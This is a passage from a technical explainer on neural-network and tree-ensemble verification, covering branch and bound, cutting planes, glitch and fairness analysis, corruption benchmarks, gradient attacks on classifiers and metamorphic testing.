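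The speed of computing bounds matters as much as their tightness. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 specifications for a small classifier of colour photographs, with a limit of one hour each. A verifier that used linear programming explored about 1,000 branches per specification and ran out of time on 36 per cent. β-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing the next ReLU, explored about 510,000 and ran out of time on 6 per cent. Hardware explains part of the difference, because the linear programming results came from that verifier's developers, who ran it on CPUs.

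A better rule for choosing which ReLU to split also helps. The simpler rule estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the ReLU with the highest estimate. A newer rule uses these estimates to shortlist a few candidates, computes the bounds each split would produce, and picks the best. It reduced the average number of branches from 510,000 to 208,000 and the timeouts to 3 per cent.

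Another of their experiments shows how many robust images can go unproved without splitting. On a network for handwritten digits with five layers of 100 units, CROWN alone proved 16.0 per cent of 1,000 images robust. β-CROWN with branch and bound, helped by tighter limits from an exact solver, proved 69.9 per cent. An attack found counterexamples for enough of the rest to show that at most 84.2 per cent were robust, which left about 14 per cent undecided.

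### Splitting the input

A verifier can also divide the input set itself. Smaller ranges leave fewer ReLUs undecided, and the upper lines of those that remain have smaller errors. For example, if both l and u halve, the largest error, −ul/(u − l), also halves.

Even interval bounds can prove the property in the example if the input range is split into three slices. For x from −1 to 0.19, they give y ≥ 0.2 + 0 − 0.19 = 0.01. For x from 0.19 to 0.57, they give y ≥ 0.2 + 0.38 − 0.57 = 0.01, and for x from 0.57 to 1, they give y ≥ 0.34. Linear bounds need only two slices because they express both terms as functions of the same x.

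Splitting the input set into slices and proving each one separately works well when the set has one unknown. A brightness offset between −0.1 and 0.1 can be cut into 1,000 slices, and within each slice no pixel value varies by more than 0.0002. Each slice needs only one proof, which is why Cohen and colleagues could cut a range of rotations into pieces of 0.0125 degrees.

A pixel ball around a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 unknowns. Halving the range of each one produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes, more than 10⁹²⁴. Halving only ten of them produces 1,024 boxes, but the other 3,062 values keep their full range in every box, so the bounds hardly improve. Xu and colleagues therefore split ReLUs for images of this size. One split can separate the cases where a unit's input is negative from those where it is positive, even if the unit depends on hundreds of pixels.

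Current tools differ in whether they split inputs, ReLUs or both. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once. Networks in the competition's benchmarks have anywhere from one or two inputs to about 1.2 million. ACAS Xu has five, and a large image classifier has about 150,000.

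Tools can also discard part of a branch without splitting it. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN verifier added such a step, Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away regions that the bounds have already ruled out, then tightens the ranges of the units over what remains. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool's developers report that the step more than halved the problem size and running time on one set of control problems.

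### Exact encodings

A verifier can instead write the whole network as a set of constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, set out the usual mixed-integer encoding, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an undecided ReLU with input z and output v, it adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

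v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ, v ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force v to equal z. If δ is 0, the first and third force v to be 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. Units that are always on or always off need no switch. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the three that linear programming uses, including the upper line. Mixed-integer solvers start from this relaxed problem and then branch on the switches, so they also use branch and bound.

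Satisfiability solvers treat verification as a logic problem and check whether any assignment of values satisfies the network's equations but violates the specification. Reluplex starts with values that satisfy the linear equations but may break some of the ReLU rules. It repairs the broken rules one at a time, and if a ReLU needs repairing too often, it splits that unit into its two cases. Its successor, Marabou, combines this kind of search with bound computations. Zhang and colleagues note in the CROWN paper that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest change that causes an error in a network with 5 inputs and 300 units. Boumazouza and colleagues, one of whom helped create both tools, say that Marabou does not scale to large networks and cannot use graphics processors.

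NeuralSAT combines the two approaches. It treats each ReLU's state as a yes-or-no variable and uses bounds on the network to detect combinations of states that cannot contain a counterexample. It then adds a rule that excludes each such combination, as modern logic solvers do, so it never has to refute that combination again.

### Cutting planes

Linear bounds lose precision when they enclose each ReLU separately. In the example, the relaxed problem reaches −0.3 by setting x = 0, ReLU(2x) = 0 and ReLU(x) = 0.5. Each value is allowed for its own unit, but the pair is impossible, because ReLU(2x) is never smaller than ReLU(x). A verifier can add this fact as a constraint:

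ReLU(x) ≤ ReLU(2x).

The last two terms of y now add up to at least zero, so y ≥ 0.2 and no split is needed. This kind of constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut. It removes points that exist only in the relaxed problem and keeps all the real ones, so it can raise the bound while keeping it sound.

Useful cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of units. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets them from a mixed-integer solver. The solver runs with branching turned off, so it only generates cuts, while a graphics processor computes bounds and explores branches in parallel. The method solved every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it proved twice as many specifications as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

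Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, found that this source of cuts dries up on large networks, where the solver may not return a single cut before time runs out. Their method, BICCOS, derives cuts from branches that the verifier has already closed. Suppose it has closed the branch in which units 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, which gives the cut

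δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

Unlike the cut in the example, this one may remove real inputs. It is still safe because the verifier has already proved that none of those inputs is a counterexample. It also applies in parts of the search where the verifier has not yet split either unit.

A cut that involves many units excludes very little, so BICCOS tries to shorten it. If unit 3 being off is enough alone to close the branch, the cut becomes δ₃ = 1, which fixes that unit as on for the rest of the search. Before the main search, BICCOS also collects cuts by exploring several shallow search trees, each starting with different splits.

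### Why the exact problem is hard

The 2017 Reluplex paper proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check, because a network can encode a logic puzzle.

Take a puzzle with yes-or-no variables p, q, r and so on, and a list of clauses such as "p or r or not q", all of which must hold. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For this clause, add the unit

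ReLU(q − p − r),

which outputs 1 when the clause fails (q is 1, p and r are 0) and 0 when it holds. Inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so for each variable add

ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y be the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The specification "y > 0 for every input" is therefore false if the puzzle has a solution and true if it has none. A verifier that settled all such specifications quickly would also solve all such puzzles quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

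This result concerns the worst case, and many trained networks are much easier to verify. In practice, running time depends heavily on how many ReLUs the initial bounds leave undecided. Each one can double the number of cases, so 30 of them allow up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of on and off. A larger perturbation radius leaves more ReLUs undecided and increases the error of each upper line, so a small increase in ε can make an easy specification unmanageable.

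The number of unknowns in the input set limits how many combinations can occur. With one unknown, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes linearly with that unknown, so it crosses zero at most once. A first layer of 1,000 units then has at most 1,001 combinations. Two unknowns allow at most 500,501, and with 1,000 or more unknowns all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are possible. Units in later layers can switch several times as one unknown varies, because their inputs bend where earlier units switch. Verifying a deep network can therefore be difficult even with few unknowns, as it was for the four-number blur queries on the wildfire detector.

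### Other kinds of layer

Sigmoid and tanh units, common in older networks and in some models for sensor data, follow a smooth S-shaped curve. CROWN encloses this curve between lines too. Where the curve bends downwards, the straight line between the ends of the range lies below it and any tangent lies above it. For a sigmoid with an input between 0 and 2, this gives

0.5 + 0.190z ≤ sigmoid(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197z.

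Where the curve bends upwards, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve and the lower line is a tangent. If the range includes parts that bend upwards and parts that bend downwards, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it further right, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it further left.

A ReLU is exactly linear on either side of zero, so zero is the natural place to split it, but a smooth curve has no such point. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) computes good splitting points for many possible ranges in advance and stores them in a table that the verifier uses during the search. Each split brings the lines closer to the curve, but a small error always remains, so the search may never finish if the true minimum of y is exactly at the specification's limit.

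Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small patch of an image. A verifier can rewrite it exactly with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). A patch of four values needs three ReLUs, and each may add another undecided unit.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are harder to bound. They multiply computed values by each other and convert the results into weights using exponentials and a division. Each step has linear bounds, and the bounds for a product have the same form as the bounds for distance when it is calculated as speed times time. But the errors in these bounds accumulate over many products. The α,β-CROWN tool supports transformers, and the 2026 competition included small vision transformers with 3,072 inputs.

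### Searching for a counterexample first

This work is wasted if the specification is false and a counterexample is easy to find. If the constant in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the best linear bound would be −0.6, which leaves the result undecided. But running the network once at x = −0.5 would give y = −0.1, a counterexample.

Many verifiers therefore begin with an attack. A common one, projected gradient descent, starts at a point in the input set, changes the input in the direction that lowers y fastest, and moves it back into the set if it has left. An attack may take a few hundred runs of the network, whereas a proof may take hours. If the attack fails, the true minimum lies between the verifier's lower bound and the lowest y the attack found.

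SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, runs this attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them proves or disproves the specification. More full-featured tools continue with branch and bound. NNV starts by running the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If none violates the specification, it computes a coarse approximation of the possible outputs, then a finer one, and tries its exact method last, if that method can handle the network.

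## How are tree ensembles verified?

CROWN and its successors enclose each ReLU between two lines, which works because a ReLU's output changes gradually with its input. A decision tree's output is instead constant inside each leaf's box and jumps at the edges. A temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can move the score by several points, while a change of ten degrees may not change it. Gradient attacks also fail on trees because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. But an ensemble has a finite number of possible outputs, one for each combination of leaves that some input can reach, so a verifier can get an exact answer by finding the highest and lowest of them.

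An alarm with two trees illustrates the difficulty. Tree 1 outputs −1 below 60 °C and +4 otherwise. Tree 2 outputs +2 below 58 °C and −3 otherwise. The alarm sounds when the two outputs add up to more than 0.

| Temperature | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 58 °C | −1 | +2 | 1 | on |
| From 58 °C to just below 60 °C | −1 | −3 | −4 | off |
| 60 °C and above | +4 | −3 | 1 | on |

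Suppose the specification requires that the score never exceed 3. The quickest check adds up each tree's highest value, 4 + 2 = 6. Because 6 is above 3, this check cannot settle whether the specification holds. But the leaf with value 4 requires at least 60 °C and the leaf with value 2 requires less than 58 °C, so no input reaches both. The true maximum is 1, so the specification holds. Like interval bounds on a neural network, the quick check is loose because it treats parts of the model as independent when they depend on the same input.

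### One tree and many trees

For a single tree, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The method computes how far the input must move to enter each leaf's box. For each feature, the distance is zero if the input is already within the box's range, and otherwise the gap to the nearest edge. The largest of these distances is the distance to the leaf. The distance to the nearest leaf with a different class is the smallest change that alters the answer.

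The reactor tree returns a risk of 0.9 above 90 °C, 0.6 at lower temperatures if the pressure is above 6 bar, and 0.1 otherwise. At 85 °C and 5 bar the risk is 0.1. An alarm set at 0.5 would sound if the temperature rose by just over 5 degrees or the pressure by just over 1 bar. Chen and colleagues scale each feature to run from 0 to 1 so that these distances can be compared. If the temperature can range over 200 degrees and the pressure over 10 bar, the distances are 0.025 and 0.1, so the 0.9 leaf is nearer. Different ranges could make the 0.6 leaf nearer.

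Deciding whether any input can push a tree ensemble's score above 0 is NP-complete. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* by converting a logical formula into an ensemble with one tree for each clause. If the formula has 13 clauses, each tree returns 1 when its clause holds and −13 when it fails. An input that satisfies every clause scores 13, and any other input scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. The score can therefore exceed 0 exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

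With few features the problem is easier. Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time grows no faster than the smaller of

nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ.

With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The count that depends on the number of features is 1,600², or about 2.6 million, for two features, which a computer can handle. For 20 features it is about 10⁶⁴, so the result does not help with most real tabular datasets.

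### The mixed-integer encoding

Kantchelian and colleagues express the ensemble as a mixed-integer program, the kind of problem that some verifiers also use for ReLU networks. Each threshold gets a variable that must be 0 or 1. In the alarm, let p be 1 if the temperature is below 58 °C and q be 1 if it is below 60 °C. Every temperature below 58 is also below 60, so the program needs the constraint

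p ≤ q.

Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. In tree 1, the leaf worth −1 has the value q and the leaf worth +4 has the value 1 − q. Tree 2 works the same way with p, so the score is

−q + 4(1 − q) + 2p − 3(1 − p) = 1 − 5(q − p).

With the constraint p ≤ q, the maximum is 1. Without it, the solver could set p = 1 and q = 0, which would mean an impossible temperature that is below 58 but not below 60, and get 6.

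In deeper trees, further constraints link each question to the leaves beneath it. If the answer is yes, the variable for every leaf on the "no" side must be 0, and vice versa. Trees that test the same feature against the same threshold use the same variable for that question. An engineer can also add linear rules about the features, such as a requirement that a patient be in exactly one ward.

The solver can also find the smallest change that alters the classification. The score is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so the program only needs the distance from the input to each interval, which it can include as a constant. At 59 °C the alarm is off, and the smallest change that turns it on is an increase of one degree.

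Kantchelian and colleagues used the encoding to compare models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 trees misclassified at most 0.25 per cent of the test images, about the same as a neural network and a support vector machine. But on 100 images that all the models classified correctly, the tree ensembles needed the smallest alterations to change their answers, whether the team counted altered pixels or measured the size of the change. The comparison somewhat favours the neural network and the support vector machine, because the team could test those two only with attacks, which may miss the smallest change.

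### Leaves that fit together

Chen and colleagues treat the problem as a search in a graph. Each leaf is a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. The verifier first removes every leaf whose box lies outside the input set. In the alarm example, tree 1 has leaves A (−1) and B (+4), and tree 2 has leaves C (+2) and D (−3). The lines are A–C, A–D and B–D, with sums of 1, −4 and 1. No line joins B and C because their boxes don't overlap, so no input can produce their sum of 6.

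With more trees, the verifier looks for cliques, which are groups of one leaf from each tree in which a line joins every pair. A clique always corresponds to a real input because the leaves are boxes. If boxes overlap in pairs, their ranges on each feature also overlap in pairs, and such ranges always have a value common to all of them. Taking a shared value for each feature gives an input that reaches all the leaves. This would not work for some other shapes, such as discs, because three discs can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

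Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the method merges the trees in small groups. It might combine 100 trees into 50 pairs, list the compatible leaves in each pair, and add up the highest sum from each pair. The total is an upper bound on the score, at least as tight as the sum of the 100 separate maxima. Merging the pairs into groups of four can tighten it again. The bound is exact once all the trees are in one group, but engineers can stop at any stage and keep a valid bound. Veritas, the program by Devos and colleagues, works with the same kind of graph.

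The graph method can be much faster than exact solving. On a boosted model of particle-collision data, the mixed-integer solver needed an average of 68 minutes per input to find the exact smallest change that would alter the answer, which averaged 0.0028. The graph method took 1.29 seconds and guaranteed, on average, that no change below 0.0022 would alter the answer. Letting the solver's 0-or-1 variables take fractional values still took 50 minutes per input and gave a guarantee of only 0.00035. Chen and colleagues ran the two slower methods on 50 inputs and their own on 500, so the averages are not perfectly comparable.

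### Splitting the input and using logic solvers

Abstraction and refinement starts with a coarse description of the model and adds detail only where needed to settle the question. For the alarm, the coarse description could be the range of values each tree can give between 50 and 70 °C, which allows a score of 6. If the verifier splits the temperature range at 59 °C, tree 1 can only give −1 in the lower part and tree 2 can only give −3 in the upper part. The score is then at most 1 in both parts, which completes the proof. Splitting at thresholds always ends, because the score is constant between one threshold and the next.

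Satisfiability solvers take the trees as a list of rules, such as "if the temperature is at least 60, tree 1's value is 4", along with the violation to look for. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with mixed-integer programming on 15 models, with a limit of 5,000 seconds, and found it much slower. On ten of the models, the satisfiability solver Z3 did not finish a single query. On one diabetes model where both solvers finished every query, Z3 took 1,149 seconds on average and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi took 0.78.

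### Glitches

The two-tree alarm has a fault that neither tree shows alone. It is on at 57.9 °C, off at 59 °C and on again at 60 °C. Chandra and colleagues call this kind of sudden reversal a glitch. It consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ only in one feature i and increase in that order. The output at x must be either lower than both of the others or higher than both, and the reversal must be steep:

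min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ) ≥ α.

The left-hand side is the glitch's magnitude. For the alarm, both jumps are 5 and the outer temperatures are 2.1 degrees apart, so the magnitude is 5/2.1, or about 2.4.

The steepness condition separates probable errors from sensible reversals. A reactor may be dangerous when too cold as well as too hot, so its alarm could rightly sound below 20 °C and at 90 °C or above. With the same jumps of 5, that reversal has a magnitude of about 5/70, or 0.07. Setting α to 1 would flag the two-degree gap and accept the 70-degree one. The magnitude depends on the feature's units, so Chandra and colleagues scale real-valued features to the range 0 to 1.

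A model that is monotonic in a feature has no glitches in that feature. Chandra and colleagues knew of no tool that checks tree ensembles for monotonicity, although the mixed-integer encoding could express the check using two copies of the ensemble. Testing local robustness is a poor substitute for looking for glitches, because robustness fails at every class boundary, including those the model needs. Around test points from a diabetes dataset, one ensemble had 392 robustness violations. In 389 of them, the nearby training data contained both classes, so a change of class there is unsurprising. A local search found 23 glitches, which leaves an engineer far fewer cases to examine.

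Finding a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, which apply at most four tests to an input. Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, makes three copies of the mixed-integer encoding, one for each of the three inputs that make up a glitch, and searches the whole input space. It found a glitch of magnitude at least 0.001 in 14 of the 15 models when searching across all features, each within 438 seconds. It timed out on the fifteenth, but searching one feature at a time found glitches there too. The team reports that most searches finish within the time limit on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8.

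Finding the steepest glitch in a model takes longer, because the solver has to rule out anything steeper. Vikriti finished this search on ten models, taking from 0.013 seconds to 74 minutes per model, and timed out on five. After a time-out, it still returns the steepest glitch it has found, but a steeper one may exist.

### Sensitivity and fairness

A plant engineer may want to know whether one faulty sensor could change the alarm's answer, whatever the other sensors read. An ensemble is sensitive to a chosen set of features S if two inputs x and x′ exist such that

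xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every feature j outside S, and |f(x) − f(x′)| > G,

where G is the largest acceptable difference in output. The engineer can also limit how far the features in S may change. A local robustness query starts from a recorded input, but here the verifier has to search for both inputs.

The same definition covers a common form of individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. If S contains protected attributes such as race and sex, a violation is a pair of people who differ only in those attributes and receive clearly different outputs. Naik, Garg and colleagues note in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) that earlier researchers had proved the problem NP-hard and built tools that find one such pair.

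Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use a broader version in which the other features may also differ slightly. Almost every model fails this version. In a loan model with an income threshold, for example, two applicants just above and just below the threshold can get different decisions. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the user exclude predictions whose confidence is below a chosen level.

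### Counting violations

One violating pair proves that a model is sensitive, but doesn't show how much of the input space is affected. Naik and colleagues count the sensitive regions. The thresholds in an ensemble divide the input space into boxes, and a box is a sensitive region if changing the results of a few threshold tests on features in S leads to another box whose output differs by more than G. The two-tree alarm has three regions, with scores of 1, −4 and 1. With G = 4 and one changed test result allowed, all three are sensitive, because each has a neighbour whose score differs by 5.

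The count weights every region equally, so the two-degree gap counts as much as the whole range below 58 °C. If 1 per cent of a model's regions are sensitive, the model may therefore be sensitive for far more or far less than 1 per cent of the inputs it receives in use.

XCount divides the problem by the values of the sensitive features. For each pair of values, it removes the branches that those values make unreachable and builds a compact diagram of all the remaining regions that contain violations. The same region can appear in several diagrams, so adding up their totals would count it more than once. To avoid this, XCount keeps a random sample of the regions and removes duplicates as it goes. Whenever the sample grows too large, it discards about half and halves the sampling rate. If 5,000 regions remain at a rate of 1 in 1,024, the estimate is 5.12 million regions.

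XCount's user chooses the error margin and confidence level. In the main experiments, the estimate had to be within 10 per cent of the true count with at least 90 per cent probability. Naik and colleagues ran 3,194 cases from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per case, XCount solved 1,552 cases and the best general-purpose counting program solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds; the largest model had 4,597 thresholds. Where an exact count was available, 99 per cent of XCount's estimates were within the 10 per cent margin.

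Zhao and colleagues measure the share of the input space for which the model is fair. Their tool, BoxQTE, uses a satisfiability solver to find pairs of boxes that contain a violation, then computes the size of the violating part. It gives lower and upper limits on the share throughout the run, and an exact result if the run finishes. For example, if it has shown that 70 per cent of the space is fair and 5 per cent is unfair, the share must lie between 70 and 95 per cent.

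BoxQTE finished all 25 of its main test cases within ten minutes, in 131 seconds on average, while the best of three versions of abstraction and refinement finished nine. The cases used five datasets and ensembles of 50 trees with a depth of 3, so the results are little evidence of how BoxQTE performs on larger models. Zhao and colleagues warn that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with ensemble size. The measure also gives equal weight to all combinations of feature values, including those that rarely or never occur.

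Mapping all the regions where a model violates a property can uncover violations that a search misses. In a model trained on law-school records, about 0.09 per cent of the input space violated fairness. Two of the four testing programs in the comparison ran for an hour without finding a violation. BoxQTE mapped the violating regions in under four minutes, and sampling from them produced nearly a million examples of violations.

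### Training trees to be robust or monotonic

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) sorts robust training methods into three groups. The first group changes how a tree chooses its thresholds, penalizing a threshold if many training examples lie close enough to cross it. The second changes how boosting builds each new tree. The third and simplest group adds random noise to the training data.

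Robust training can help a lot, but the gain varies by dataset. In Chen and colleagues' exact measurements on 50 images of handwritten digits, one of these methods raised the average smallest change that altered a boosted model's answer from 0.011 to 0.264 of the pixel range. On the particle-collision data, the average rose only from 0.0028 to 0.0084.

The gain may apply only to the kind of change used in training. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble on images in which an attack had altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels by any amount. The ensemble withstood changes to more pixels than before, with no loss of accuracy, but became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels. The exact solver also failed to finish on this ensemble within a day.

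Gerlach and colleagues found a similar conflict on six tabular datasets. The methods that gave the best accuracy under attack for their training time usually produced models that took a long time to verify. They set the perturbation radius so that attacks would reduce an ordinary random forest's accuracy by about 10 per cent. That choice suits a comparison of training methods, but an engineer with a sensor's data sheet would use the sensor's error instead.

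An ensemble is easy to verify if every tree has only one split, as in the two-tree alarm. A verifier can group the trees by feature, and each group adds up to a step function of that feature. The lowest score over a box is the sum of each function's lowest value within its feature's range. Gerlach and colleagues include a method that trains such ensembles for provable robustness. However, these ensembles cannot represent how two features act together, such as a pressure that is dangerous only at high temperatures.

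Training can also enforce monotonicity. If no tree's output falls as a feature rises, the sum of the trees cannot fall either, so the training program can reject any split that would make a tree's output fall. XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, offers this option. It would reject tree 2 of the alarm, whose value falls at 58 °C, and so prevent the glitch. The rule is stricter than necessary, because an ensemble can be monotonic even if one of its trees is not. It is also unsuitable where the risk actually falls and then rises. Chandra and colleagues leave open how to train models without glitches in general.

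### Support vector machines and tabular networks

A support vector machine scores an input by comparing it with selected training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where K measures similarity. If K is linear, the whole formula reduces to a weighted sum of the features, and the lowest score within ε of an input is its score there minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Other choices of K are harder. A common one falls off with distance along a bell curve. A verifier can bound each term from the nearest and farthest points of the input set, but adding these bounds ignores that every term depends on the same x. For polynomial K, Naik and colleagues cite a method that verifies individual fairness with semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices. It is sound but not complete.

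Existing algorithms can verify neural networks on tabular data. These networks often have few inputs, which makes splitting the input set more practical than for images. Fairness queries need two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. One tool that Naik and colleagues describe reduces this number by removing units that stay inactive. Another, FairQuant, reports the percentages of inputs that it has proved fair and unfair, and leaves the rest undecided when it reaches its limit on refinement steps.

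## What can testing show, and how much confidence does a clean test give?

Verifiers leave many specifications undecided, and some operating conditions have no formula to verify. Testing is still possible in these cases because it needs only a runnable model and inputs. How much a test shows depends on how engineers choose the inputs. A deliberate search for failures usually finds more of them than random sampling, but only random sampling supports an estimate of how often the model will fail in use.

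### Fixed sets of corrupted images

The simplest robustness test adds artificial damage to an ordinary test set and measures accuracy again. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known suite, ImageNet-C. It is built from 50,000 images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image is altered by 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, which produces 3.75 million test images.

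Mean corruption error measures a model's errors on corrupted images relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each of the 15 corruptions, the model's error rates at the five severities are added up and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The 15 ratios are then averaged and expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a much deeper network, scored 76.7. On clean images it made only 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet (an error rate of 23.9 per cent against 43.5), so its advantage was much smaller on corrupted images.

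The average can hide a weakness to one type of corruption. ResNet-50 scored 57 for brightness but 89 for frosted-glass blur. The average also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although they don't occur equally often for any camera. An engineer therefore learns more from the separate scores for the conditions in the operational design domain.

A good score means less if developers have trained the model on the corruptions used in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which training on one type of blur did not make networks robust to others. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that training networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns helped them cope with new pattern shapes, but not with new colours.

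Newer test suites cover more kinds of corruption. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests its method for making networks more robust on ImageNet-C and two successors, one that adds 10 corruptions and another with 12 that use the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Other collections contain no artificial corruption. ImageNet-R, for example, has 30,000 artistic and cartoon versions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). These images test whether a model recognizes shapes in an unfamiliar style, which matters less for a runway camera than recognizing them in fog.

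Larger models tend to do better on these tests. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image models on six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on an average of 10.3 per cent of those images. The failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. People were still more reliable. Six volunteers sorted pattern-covered images into ten classes with over 93 per cent accuracy at every pattern strength, while several of the networks often did much worse even at the weakest.

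The severity levels have no physical units, so an engineer whose system must work in visibility down to 800 metres cannot tell which fog level to use. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that these suites usually group corruptions by benchmark design, not by how a camera forms an image. At the highest severity, some images may be too damaged to test a model fairly. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object.

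### Attacks that follow the gradient

A corruption suite measures average performance on damage that someone chose in advance. An attack looks for the worst input near a given one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which many verifiers run before attempting a proof, repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

The loss L measures how far the model's scores are from the correct answer y, and the gradient ∇L shows how L changes with each pixel. The attack raises each pixel by the step size η if doing so increases the loss, and otherwise lowers the pixel by η. The projection Π then moves any value outside the perturbation radius back to its edge.

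Suppose two pixels start at 0.50, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.02, and the loss grows when the first pixel gets lighter and the second gets darker. The attack moves them to 0.52 and 0.48, then to 0.54 and 0.46. The third step would give 0.56 and 0.44, so the projection moves them back to 0.55 and 0.45. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so a step takes little more computation for thousands of pixels than for two.

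PGD can miss a failure when its starting point is poor. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the score

y = 0.5 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x − 1.8),

which must stay above zero. It fails when x is between 0.5 and 0.65. If the attack starts at x = 1, the slope leads it down to the failure. If it starts at x = −0.5, both units are off, the slope is zero and the attack never moves.

Testers therefore repeat the attack from several random starting points and combine different attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues describe AutoAttack, a standard combination that needs no tuning, and RobustBench, a public ranking of models that uses AutoAttack by default. Accuracy under attack is still only an upper limit on the share of images on which the model is correct and locally robust, because a better attack may find more failures.

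### Searching a simulator

A simulator lets testers change the scene as well as the pixels. To test a steering network, they might vary the height of the sun, the fog density and the car's starting position. Each simulated drive returns a safety score, such as the car's smallest distance from the edge of the road. A search program keeps the conditions with the lowest scores, varies them and runs the simulator again.

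This search doesn't need gradients, so it also works when the tester can't see inside the simulator and the control software. Its results are easy to interpret, and an engineer learns more from "the car leaves the road with the sun 8 degrees above the horizon and light fog" than from a pattern of pixel changes. But each drive takes much longer than one run of the network, and a failure may come from a flaw in the simulator. Simulated drives can also be used to check computed bounds, as in the driving study by Ghalan and colleagues.

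The share of failing runs in such a search doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in real driving. If 40 of 200 runs fail, the search has found a dangerous region of driving conditions and kept testing near it. That region might account for a tenth of real driving or almost none.

### Related inputs and neuron coverage

Labelling test inputs is expensive, and often nobody knows the exact right output, such as the ideal steering angle for a photograph. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking whether related inputs produce related outputs. If a steering network outputs 5 degrees left for a road image, it should output about 5 degrees right for the mirror image. A large discrepancy means that at least one output is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

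Hendrycks and Dietterich's second suite, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. For most kinds of change, the score is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the model assigns the two frames different classes. In a camera system on a taxiing aircraft, such changes in class could make a warning about a person appear and disappear.

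A model that outputs "negative" for every image passes this test because its output never changes. The relation can also be wrong. Mirroring an image of a road where traffic keeps to the right produces one where it keeps to the left, and the correct steering angles may differ by more than their sign. Monotonicity is also a relation between two inputs, as is Refaeli and colleagues' requirement that a stronger fire never get a lower score. A tester can check these relations on sampled pairs, while a verifier tries to prove them for all pairs in a set.

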